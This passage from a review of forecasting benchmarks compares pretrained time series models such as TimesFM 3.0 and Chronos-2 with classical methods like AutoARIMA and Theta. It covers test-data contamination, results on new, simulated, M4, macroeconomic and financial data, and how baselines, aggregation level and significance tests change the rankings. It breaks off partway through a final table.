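When data leakage like that in M4 affects a pretrained forecaster, researchers call it contamination. In the worst case, the model trained on the test values. It may also have trained on earlier parts of the same series or on related series. Classical methods largely avoid this problem because they estimate their parameters from one series, using only values up to the forecast origin.

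Contamination is hard to rule out because most benchmarks use data that were already public when the developers trained their models. Meyer and colleagues examined 401 data sets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Ebrahim and colleagues report that only about 6% of these data sets had never appeared in any model's training data. At least one model had trained on each of the others, but not necessarily all 22.

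In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, an overlap of only 0.1% changed MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that these experiments show what leakage can do, but don't measure how much it has improved any released model's scores.

GIFT-Eval relies on developers to declare leakage. By September 2026, they had declared it for seventeen entries, none of them in the top ten. Google states that the real data used to train TimesFM 3.0 came from Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and a collection that the GIFT-Eval team designed to exclude the benchmark's test data sets. Outsiders can't fully check such statements, because developers usually only summarize their training data.

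Qiao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building TIME from 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. All seven models in the table above improve on the seasonal naive forecast by more on TIME than on GIFT-Eval. If most of their success on GIFT-Eval came from memorised test data, they should have done worse on the new data. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the seasonal naive forecast may be worse on TIME. TIME's data are now public, so future models may train on them.

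Ansari and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained one version of Chronos-2 only on artificial series, so it could not have memorised any real data. Its skill score on fev-bench was 32.9%, compared with 35.2% for a version trained the same way on real and artificial series. Both scores are about twice that of the classical combination. The developers could still have designed the artificial series with the benchmark in mind, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the lead over classical methods. Memorisation could easily affect the order of the best models, though, because their scores are less than two points apart.

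### Thirteen methods on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested models on observations from after 1 January 2026. They compared four classical methods, six pretrained models and three methods trained on each group of series: N-BEATS, an LSTM, and LightGBM, which uses decision trees. The data cover Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, the Danish electricity grid and exchange rates. The researchers fixed the rules for selecting series before seeing any results.

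The table gives mean MASE for the best method of each type. In every group, a neural network was the best of the three methods trained on that group.

| Group | Series | Horizon | Best classical method | Best method trained on the group | Best pretrained model | Best mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 14 days | AutoARIMA, 0.928 | N-BEATS, 0.870 | TimesFM 3.0, 0.689 | TimesFM 3.0 |
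| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | Theta, 1.499 | LSTM, 1.202 | TimesFM 3.0, 1.073 | TimesFM 3.0 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 8 months | Theta, 0.746 | LSTM, 0.786 | Chronos-2, 0.620 | Moirai 2.0 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | AutoARIMA, 1.191 | N-BEATS, 1.093 | Chronos-2, 1.043 | Chronos-2 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | AutoARIMA, 1.024 | N-BEATS, 0.903 | Chronos-2, 0.895 | TimesFM 3.0 |
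| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | Theta, 1.045 | N-BEATS, 1.227 | Chronos-2, 1.155 | Theta |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | Seasonal naive, 2.405 | N-BEATS, 2.539 | Chronos-2, 2.390 | TimesFM 2.5 |

Pretrained models are the most accurate in the first five groups, with errors 12% to 28% below those of the best classical method. Theta is the most accurate on electricity. A pretrained model has the best score on exchange rates, but the 13 methods do not differ significantly there under a Friedman test, which checks whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

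#### Did every model predate the test data?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models came out before 1 January 2026. This is wrong for TimesFM 3.0, which Google released on 31 August 2026, according to Ebrahim and colleagues. By then the test periods were essentially over, including the longest, which ran from January to August.

TimesFM 3.0 probably did not train on the test values. According to Google's documentation, its Wikipedia data end in November 2023 and its search data at the end of 2022. The study relies on that documentation for TimesFM 3.0, but the other five models could not have seen the test values, which did not exist when those models were trained. Qiao and colleagues date the releases of TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt between November 2024 and October 2025.

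The mistake doesn't change the main result. Without TimesFM 3.0, the lowest mean MASE would be 0.695 on daily Wikipedia data and 1.089 on weekly data, both from TimesFM 2.5. Chronos-2 has the lowest mean MASE in the other three groups where a pretrained model ranks first.

#### How much the individual results establish

The 28% lead on weekly Wikipedia data overstates the difference between the two families. Page views can follow a yearly pattern, but the classical methods could not model it because Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the seasonal period for weekly data to 1. They had tried a period of 52, but the search for a seasonal ARIMA model ran out of memory. A pretrained model does not need a specified seasonal period and can use any yearly pattern it detects in the history.

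Theta's win on electricity is also weak evidence. It has the best mean rank in the group, but it is not significantly better than any of the pretrained models. Every group has a single forecast origin, so all 46 electricity series cover the same 48 hours, New Year's Day and the day after, on one country's grid. Electricity use on a public holiday is unusual, and another two days might produce a different winner. Moghadasi and Ghaderi interpret the result as no evidence that pretrained models are better, rather than proof that they are worse.

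The exchange-rate result is what theory predicts for series that are close to random walks. With only 29 series, however, the test could have missed a modest difference.

On monthly Wikipedia data, the best pretrained model depends on how the errors are combined:

| Model | Mean MASE | Mean rank among 13 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.620 | 5.20 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.621 | 5.22 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.623 | 5.44 |
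| Moirai 2.0 | 0.629 | 5.15 |

Chronos-2 has the lowest mean MASE, while Moirai 2.0 has the best mean rank but the highest mean MASE of the four. Moirai 2.0 probably does slightly better on many series and worse by a larger margin on others. The differences are only 1.5% in MASE and 0.05 places in rank, so neither measure is a good reason to choose one model over the other. Switching between mean MASE and mean rank doesn't change the comparison with classical methods here. Theta, the best classical method on both, has a mean MASE of 0.746 and a mean rank of 7.09.

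#### Familiarity with a domain

A model that was not trained on the test values may still have been trained on very similar data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that Wikipedia page views made up most of the training data for TimesFM, at about 100 billion observations. The pretrained models' largest gains over classical methods are also on Wikipedia data.

Wikipedia series might suit all pretrained models. To separate the two explanations, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against one another on each series. The two TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of the three Chronos models on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead on the other 754. All the models forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the data can't explain the larger lead on Wikipedia series on its own.

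The change is unlikely to be chance, but familiarity isn't the only possible cause. TimesFM's design might be better at handling the sudden spikes common in page views. The study also has only one domain known to dominate a model's training data.

Familiarity also seems to explain only a small part of the lead over classical methods. On daily Wikipedia data, Chronos-2's error is 21% below AutoARIMA's, and TimesFM 3.0's is 26% below. On weekly data, their errors are 26% and 28% below Theta's, respectively, and on monthly data Chronos-2 is slightly ahead. If familiarity caused the whole difference between the two models, it would account for at most about five percentage points of the lead. The effect could be larger if Chronos-2 also trained on similar data.

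### TimesFM 3.0 on simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided memorised test data in a different way, by generating 7,200 new series. They used nine processes: four ARIMA-type processes (one seasonal), seasonal exponential smoothing with a trend, a sudden shift in level, growth that levels off, intermittent demand, and changing volatility. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), giving 36 scenarios. The methods forecast 12 steps ahead.

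The ratios in the table compare each method's mean MASE with the lowest in the same scenario among the six main methods.

| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two shortest seasonal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
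| AutoETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM 3.0 wins 16 scenarios, more than any other method, and is never more than 31% worse than the best method. However, four of those wins are on intermittent demand, where forecasting zero at every step gives an even lower MASE. It also has no clear advantage over AutoARIMA. In signed-rank tests, it was significantly better in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in nine.

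#### Seasonal data

The comparison with AutoARIMA depends strongly on how many seasonal cycles are available. With 24 monthly observations there are only two cycles, and AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model. Its mean MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process was 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM 3.0. AutoETS failed in the same way on series generated by an exponential smoothing process, scoring 3.03 against 1.15 for TimesFM 3.0. A method from the same family as the process that generated the data can therefore still fail when it has too little data to estimate the seasonal pattern.

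With at least four cycles, AutoARIMA's error on the seasonal ARIMA process was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM 3.0's. On the seasonal exponential smoothing process, it was 4% to 12% lower. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM 3.0 on the seasonal ARIMA process at every length.

The classical methods had some advantage because the researchers set their seasonal period to 12, while TimesFM 3.0 received only the past values. But the missing period doesn't seem to be the main problem, because when the researchers added the time of year as an input, TimesFM's error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

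#### Limits of the worst-case result

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the design and the main tests before producing any forecasts, but chose the worst ratio as a summary after seeing the results. They then checked this summary by drawing random parameters for every series, and in some versions added outliers or more extreme noise. The worst ratio for TimesFM 3.0 rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, compared with 2.09 to 2.32 for the best classical method.

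Much of this gap comes from comparing the classical methods with a seasonal naive forecast that is given the correct period. In another version, the classical methods had to test for seasonality themselves, and with only 24 observations they treated every series as non-seasonal. The seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the shortest seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.09 to 4.26, so it was no longer the best method there. AutoARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30, but its worst ratio fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM 3.0's 1.55.

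Other pretrained models were no safer than AutoARIMA. In the original design, the worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5, 2.24 for TiRex (a small model with 35 million parameters), 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

TimesFM 3.0 also lost its advantage at long horizons. Excluding the process that levels off, its worst ratio at steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. The longest series from the process that levels off had already settled near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM 3.0 predicted an average of 128 by step 48. Its MASE there over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 also wrongly predicted a decline.

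TimesFM 3.0 cannot have memorised the test values of newly simulated series, but it may still have learned from similar processes, because Google trained it partly on artificial series. The results on simulated series also transfer poorly to individual real ones. Ebrahim and colleagues used the results on the simulated series most similar to a real M4 series to predict whether TimesFM 3.0 or AutoARIMA would do better on it, and the predictions were no better than a constant guess.

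### M4 monthly data

Ebrahim and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 1,000 monthly series from M4. They compared the models' forecasts with the original ones from 2018, using the competition's test period and OWA.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 7.82% | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 7.88% | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| Smyl | 7.98% | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 7.95% | 0.912 | 0.849 |
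| TiRex | 8.04% | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.11% | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 8.05% | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 8.15% | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 8.16% | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 8.50% | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 8.40% | 0.971 | 0.900 |

Four entries from 2018 outperform every pretrained model. Their developers built them for this competition and could train them on its 100,000 series, so they are harder to beat than an off-the-shelf classical method. They also had no access to the test values, which had been public for years when the pretrained models were trained.

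Contamination may have affected some of the pretrained models' scores. Amazon trained the original Chronos models on the M4 monthly series, but held back the 18-month test period at the end of each one. Chronos-Bolt may have been trained on these series too, yet it scored worst of the five pretrained models.

The gaps between the top-ranked methods are small. A test on the mean ranks found no significant difference between FFORMA, which ranked first, and nine other methods, including TiRex, Chronos-2, TimesFM 3.0 and the classical combination.

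TimesFM 3.0 has a lower sMAPE than the classical combination but the same MASE, so its better OWA comes entirely from sMAPE. The combination has a slightly better mean rank on MASE, 10.58 against 10.69. Among the pretrained models, TimesFM 3.0 is ahead of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on sMAPE but behind both on MASE.

#### Short and long histories

The M4 series in this sample are long, with a median of 281 observations before the test period. To test the methods with less data, Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the forecasts using only the most recent part of each history. They kept the MASE scale from the full history, so only the data given to the methods changed.

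| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With two years of data, the error of TimesFM 3.0 is 11% below AutoARIMA's and 5% below the combination's. With four years, the combination is as accurate as TimesFM 3.0. The classical methods also performed poorly in the simulations when they had two seasonal cycles of data. These results suggest that pretrained models are most useful on monthly data when the history is short.

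### Macroeconomic data from 2025 and 2026

The last test by Ebrahim and colleagues used 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US macroeconomic indicators. Each method received the 20 years of data up to December 2024 and forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM 3.0 was released after this period, so we again rely on Google's statement about when its training data end to conclude that they exclude the test months.

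AutoARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the classical combination both scored 0.556, and TimesFM 3.0 scored 0.607, 12% worse than AutoARIMA. The median MASE of TimesFM 3.0 was only 4% worse than AutoARIMA's, at 0.426 compared with 0.411.

A few large errors explain most of the difference between the two summaries. On some series, TimesFM 3.0 extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates, much too far. On a typical series, it was almost as accurate as AutoARIMA. The mean still matters to an analyst who needs a forecast of every indicator, because interest rates are among the most important series for many users.

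The difference from AutoARIMA is not statistically significant. TimesFM 3.0 significantly beat only the seasonal naive forecast. The test also has only one forecast origin, and many economic series move together, so the 101 series provide much less evidence than 101 independent series would.

Chronos-2 and TiRex came out during the test period. On only the months from November 2025 onwards, AutoARIMA still ranked first, at 0.722. TimesFM 3.0 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks.

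### Computing time and licences

Where accuracy is similar, running time may decide the choice. Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations each. Theta took 9 milliseconds per series, AutoETS 107, and AutoARIMA about 2,400. TimesFM 3.0 took 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and 47 on an ordinary processor using 12 threads. It is therefore faster than AutoARIMA, and than any combination that includes AutoARIMA, but slower than Theta.

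The gap in running time grows as series and seasonal periods get longer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that AutoARIMA took five times as long per series as a pretrained model on weekly data and 2,689 times as long on hourly weather data.

Google released the weights of TimesFM 3.0 for non-commercial use only, so a business would need a separate agreement to forecast its sales with them. The licences for TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt permit commercial use.

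## How data, level, baseline and significance test change the result

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests, pretrained models beat Theta easily on Wikipedia page views and lost to it on Danish electricity. A study of either group alone would have given a misleading picture of the other. Besides the data, researchers choose whether to forecast totals or the parts that make them up, which simple methods to include, and how to test the differences. Each of these choices can change which method appears to win.

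### The choice of data sets

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) measures how much a researcher could gain by choosing data sets selectively. It ranks 13 classical and neural methods by sMAPE on 13 data sets, then re-ranks them on smaller selections. By choosing among the 715 possible selections of four data sets, a researcher could make any one of six methods (46%) look like the best and put any one of ten (77%) in the top three.

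These figures are for the most favourable selections, so they don't show how often authors choose their data this way. But the same bias can arise without any intent to mislead. A researcher who develops a method on four familiar data sets, and drops every idea that fails there, will end up with a method that suits those four. ETS's results depended less on the selection than the neural methods' results did, so using few data sets is a bigger problem for claims about neural methods.

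*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* reaches a similar conclusion about models trained separately on each data set. It trains about 5,000 networks to choose settings for eight models, compares the models on 14 data sets, and finds no overall winner.

Adding data sets helps less if their series are alike. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts series into eight types by whether trend, seasonality and forecastability are each strong or weak. Forecastability is high when a few regular cycles account for most of a series' movement, and low when the series looks like random noise. In GIFT-Eval, 50.7% of the series belong to the type that is weak on all three, so an average over series would mostly reflect how well a method handles noise. The effect on GIFT-Eval's own leaderboard is less clear, because the leaderboard gives equal weight to each task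 rather than each series.

Xue and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,290 series with roughly equal numbers of each type. Crossformer, a neural model they trained on the same source of data, has the best mean rank (2.86), followed by Chronos-2 (3.36). But Chronos-2 ranks fifth of the ten methods on mean absolute error, behind four neural models trained on that source.

The ranking also depends on how much history the models receive. The trained neural models lead when given 96 past observations, and the pretrained ones lead when given 576 or more. On the series recorded every ten minutes, 96 observations cover only 16 hours, so a pretrained model's input doesn't include a full daily cycle. A trained neural model can still learn the usual daily pattern from its training data. The benchmark is balanced by type of series but not by source, since all 1,290 series record traffic on one payment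 platform, Alipay.

### Financial data

The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) compares 12 methods on 25 financial data sets. The methods range from ARIMA, ETS and Theta to Transformers, N-BEATS and TimesFM, according to FTSFR, a course page about the project. Five of the data sets contain basis spreads, which are gaps between prices or interest rates that trading should keep close together. Twelve contain returns on assets such as stocks, bonds and currencies. The other eight are mostly indicators for banks and other financial intermediaries.

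The table gives MASE and out-of-sample R². R² is one minus the ratio of a method's squared errors to those of the historical average, so zero means no improvement on that average and a negative value means a worse forecast.

| Data | Family | Median MASE | Mean MASE | Median R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | Historical average | 0.873 | 1.628 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.814 | 0.844 | −0.015 | 0.132 |
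| | Hybrid | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| | Deep learning | 0.784 | 0.803 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Basis spreads | Historical average | 1.784 | 1.638 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.569 | 0.428 |
| | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.621 | 0.552 |
| | Deep learning | 0.492 | 0.677 | 0.624 | 0.541 |
| Returns | Historical average | 0.746 | 0.839 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.832 | 0.831 | −0.038 | −0.079 |
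| | Hybrid | 0.812 | 0.816 | −0.025 | −0.347 |
| | Deep learning | 0.726 | 0.810 | −0.029 | −0.258 |
| Other | Historical average | 1.823 | 2.804 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.818 | 0.920 | 0.030 | 0.264 |
| | Hybrid | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.097 | 0.318 |
| | Deep learning | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.044 | 0.124 |

On returns, deep learning beats the historical average by 2.7% on median MASE and 3.5% on mean MASE, but its median and mean R² are both negative. The Office of Financial Research writes that no model family improves on the historical average for returns, which is true of R² but not of MASE. R² uses squared errors, which favour forecasts of the mean, while MASE favours forecasts of the median. A network that forecasts close to the median could therefore do better on MASE and worse on R². Occasional large errors probably contribute too, since deep learning's mean R² is far below its median.

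Deep learning's lead of 0.02 over the historical average in median MASE is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Its median covers 72 results, from six methods on 12 data sets, while the historical average has only 12 results. The difference in medians doesn't show that any one network beats the historical average on most of the data sets.

The mix of data also determines which family has the best mean R² overall. Hybrid methods beat classical ones on basis spreads and on the other indicators, but classical methods have the higher mean over all 25 data sets because they do less badly on returns. Without the returns, the hybrids would have the higher mean, at about 0.41 compared with 0.33.

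The table also differs from the post's text on the bank and intermediary indicators. According to the text, deep learning has the highest median accuracy, but the hybrids lead in all four columns of the table. On basis spreads, predictive accuracy doubles according to the text, but in the table the newer families lower the median MASE by about 30% compared with classical methods and raise the median R² only from 0.57 to 0.62.

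Data preparation could also change these results. Researchers have to decide, for example, which securities investors could actually trade and how to handle out-of-date prices. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, the working paper behind the post, points out that earlier studies each cleaned their own data, so their rankings reflect the cleaning as well as the methods. The paper, by Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, therefore gives every method the same prepared data.

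### Totals and single customers

A company can forecast its total sales or its sales to each customer, and the best method for one may be a poor choice for the other. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared methods on 67 months of data from Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. Field Nation's own method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods on total sales and 23rd of 25 on sales to 1,887 individual customers.

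The two comparisons also used different methods, forecast origins and error measures. When both used the same 19 methods and eight origins, the company's method still came second on the total and 17th on single customers. Giving large customers more weight moved the method only from 23rd to 20th of 25, so weighting doesn't explain the drop either.

This is probably because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month, total sales move by 7% of their average level, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. Last year's value is a good guide to a smooth seasonal total, but a customer who placed a large order last July may not place one this July.

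Islam and Mohammed then divided all 5,779 customers into groups by size and forecast each group's total. The table gives the rank of the company's method among 19 methods. WAPE is the total absolute error divided by total sales. A smooth series has sales in most months, and the amounts are fairly steady.

| Groups | Customers per group | Rank by median WAPE | Rank by mean RMSSE | Rank by mean rank | Smooth series |
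|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 27% |

Most of the fall happens at the first split, even though each of the five groups still has more than a thousand customers. Sorting customers by size is part of the reason, because it separates the few large accounts from the rest. When the researchers assigned customers to groups at random, the method's rank by WAPE fell more gradually, from 2 to 6, 10, 15 and 16.

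The rank of the company's method on the total is uncertain, because a single series provides too little evidence for an exact place. In the comparison with eight origins, switching to RMSSE moved the method from second to first, but in the table it is fifth by mean RMSSE. Its poor rank on single customers is much more certain. When the researchers redrew the sample of customers 2,000 times, the method came 23rd in 1,992 of the draws.

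#### The same test on M5

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on data from M5, the competition that followed M4. M5 covers daily sales for 30,490 product-store combinations at ten Walmart stores, and they added up these sales by month. They first compared a similar baseline with six simple methods, then added five pretrained forecasters.

| Level | Series scored | Baseline's rank among 7 | Baseline's rank among 12 |
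|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stores | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| One product in one store | 30,449 | 7 | 12 |

The best of the 12 methods also changes with the level. FlowState, a small pretrained model, is best on the total and on the stores, while damped exponential smoothing is best on single products. The pretrained models may have been trained on M5, but this can't explain why the baseline ranks last, because it also ranks last among the seven simple methods.

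The reversal should be weaker if the separate series are already smooth, and a third data set, on Australian tourism, supports this. The baseline still falls from first of seven methods on the national total to last on the 304 separate series. But only one of the other six methods is significantly better than the baseline on the separate series, compared with all six on M5.

#### Four summaries, three leaders

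The ranking on single customers also depends on how the results are summarized. The table shows eight of the 25 methods. DeepAR and NHITS were trained on all the customers together, and IMAPA is a classical method for intermittent series. The three-month average gives more weight to recent months.

| Method | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE | Mean MASE | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.806 | 0.523 | 0.932 | 10.44 |
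| NHITS | 0.809 | 0.536 | 0.929 | 10.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.926 | 10.43 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.539 | 0.929 | 10.65 |
| IMAPA | 0.838 | 0.557 | 0.975 | 10.33 |
| Three-month average | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.988 | 10.76 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.852 | 0.549 | 0.947 | 11.35 |
| Company's method | 1.090 | 0.794 | 1.216 | 16.84 |

On the same forecasts, DeepAR (neural) ranks first by mean RMSSE, TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) by median RMSSE and mean MASE, and IMAPA (classical) by mean rank. The type of method that ranks first therefore depends on the metric and how it is aggregated.

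DeepAR's lead is also less certain than it looks. DeepAR needs more history than some customers have, so its average covers 10,341 combinations of customer and origin, while TimesFM 2.5's covers 11,516. If TimesFM 2.5 has a mean RMSSE above 1.05 on the 1,175 combinations that DeepAR skips, it is more accurate than DeepAR on the ones they share. A mean that high is plausible, because customers with short histories are probably harder to forecast.

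The best model also depends on the customer's sales pattern. NHITS has the lowest mean RMSSE on smooth series, and IMAPA has the lowest when sales are infrequent but similar in size. DeepAR has the lowest when the amounts vary widely, whether or not sales are frequent.

Field Nation gained far more from replacing its weak old method than from choosing among the strong ones for each customer. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history closed 52% of the gap in RMSSE between always using the old method and picking the best method with hindsight. Averaging the three methods that did best on each customer's past data, as Field Nation does, closed 55%.

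Islam and Mohammed initially got the opposite result: the selection rule appeared much worse than the old method. They had divided the rule's errors by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error, but the other methods' errors by its larger root mean squared error. The mistake inflated only the rule's score, and the result was not absurd enough to make the mistake obvious.

### The choice of baselines

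Adding or leaving out one simple method can change the conclusion of a comparison. On Field Nation's customers, Chronos-2 has a 22% lower mean RMSSE than the company's method, but a three-month average does just as well as Chronos-2, with a mean RMSSE of 0.850 against 0.852. A paper that compared Chronos-2 only with the company's method would show just the 22% improvement.

In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that every paper on a deep-learning forecaster should compare it with strong classical and simple methods suited to the data. They focus mainly on long-horizon forecasting research, where many papers use the same nine data sets, on subjects such as electricity, road traffic and weather. Most of these series have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles, which a simple model can often capture. Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that single-layer linear models beat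 the leading Transformers on all nine data sets.

That result covers Transformers that predate today's pretrained forecasters, but it is still a good reason to include simple models. Without them, researchers could have mistaken small gains between Transformers for progress in forecasting. Saqur and colleagues also ask for more data with sudden breaks, changing volatility and other less regular behaviour. Adding simple baselines alone would not show how well a model forecasts such data.

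The right baseline depends on the data. In the financial benchmark, the historical average is hard to beat on returns but has a median MASE of 1.78 on basis spreads. Spreads can stay above or below their long-run average for months, so repeating the last value would probably be a harder baseline to beat. An R² of 0.6 against the historical average doesn't show that a method beats repeating the last value.

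Some benchmarks also put their baselines at a disadvantage. Xue and colleagues use only exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast as baselines, and both have more than twice Crossformer's error. The 96 observations at ten-minute intervals cover only 16 hours, so a seasonal naive forecast cannot repeat a full day's values. Some of the gap may therefore come from the short history rather than the skill of the neural models.

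A strong baseline is also a poor test if researchers run it badly. Hyndman, citing a 2024 review by Bergmeir, calls this the biggest problem in papers on pretrained forecasters. Researchers often tune the classical methods poorly, or test a single method where earlier studies used a more accurate combination. Hyndman advises organisations to ask how researchers tuned the baselines, and to run a rolling-origin comparison on their own data.

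Comparisons between neural models have a similar problem. According to *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, researchers often treat important design differences as minor implementation details. They may then credit a new architecture with an improvement that came from something else.

### Tests across many methods and many errors

Some of the gaps in these comparisons are small enough to be due to chance. The t-test and the signed-rank test compare two methods at a time. A benchmark with 25 methods has 300 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 15 false positives if all the methods were equally good.

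#### Friedman and Nemenyi

The Friedman test compares the mean ranks of all the methods at once. If 25 methods were equally good, each would have an expected mean rank of 13. If the actual mean ranks differ significantly, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest gap between two methods that counts as significant, called the critical difference:

critical difference = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of series or tasks, and q is a constant that grows with k. For 25 methods at the 5% level, q is about 3.65.

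Islam and Mohammed obtained a critical difference of 0.37 on the 10,341 combinations of customer and origin that every method could forecast. IMAPA's lead in mean rank over TimesFM 2.5, DeepAR, NHITS and Moirai 2.0 is smaller than that, so the differences among these five methods are not statistically significant.

The formula assumes that the 10,341 rankings are independent, but the same customer can appear at up to eight origins. Keeping one random origin per customer raised the critical difference to 0.92. This added the three-month average and FlowState to the leading group, although the order of the methods hardly changed.

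Four times as many series halve the Nemenyi test's critical difference, so with enough series even a trivial gap between forecasters becomes significant. Readers should therefore look at the size of the gap as well. Islam and Mohammed recommend the test for large data sets because they mistakenly believe that, unlike a p-value, it isn't affected by the number of series.

#### Diebold-Mariano with pooled errors

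Islam and Mohammed also used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare each method with the company's own. Goulet Coulombe notes that such tests compare average performance. A larger sample of forecast errors gives a more precise estimate of the average difference between two methods, so the test can detect smaller differences.

| Level | Errors in the test | Methods significantly better | Methods significantly worse |
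|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 126 | 0 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Single customers | 66,068 | 19 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Suppose the average difference between two methods is a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. If the errors are independent, the test statistic is 1.1 with 126 errors and 25.7 with 66,068. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the same difference is significant only with the larger number of errors. Similarly, on M5, none of six methods is significantly better than the baseline with 120 errors, but all six are with 1.4 million.

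The amount of pooling only partly explains the test results, although Islam and Mohammed conclude that it decides them. The 126 errors were enough to show that ten methods were worse than the company's. No method was significantly better on the total partly because the company's method did well there. Changing the level reversed its standing, and the larger number of errors made the reversal look almost certain.

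Pooling can also exaggerate the evidence, because one economic shock can affect thousands of customers in the same month. To check this, the researchers averaged the error differences over all customers in each month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's method remained significantly better. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) similarly averages the differences across stocks each day before running the test.

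The significance test and the ranking by mean error can favour different methods. LightGBM has a better mean RMSSE and mean MASE than the company's method, but it is significantly worse on the Diebold-Mariano test. The test probably uses errors measured in money, which give large customers more weight, while the ranking scales each customer's errors before averaging them.

#### Resampling related tasks together

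Public leaderboards more often have too few independent tasks than too many errors. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a comparison depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. It resamples the tasks with replacement 10,000 times, calculates the ratio of two models' scores each time, and takes the middle 95% of the ratios as a confidence interval.

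The researchers draw GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks in 55 groups, each containing all the horizons for one data set and frequency. Drawing the tasks separately would treat results from the same data at different horizons as independent. The table gives the ratio of their pretrained model's MASE to that of each of three other models, and a ratio below 1 means that their model is more accurate.

| Compared with | GIFT-Eval ratio | 95% interval | TIME ratio | 95% interval |
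|---|---|---|---|---|
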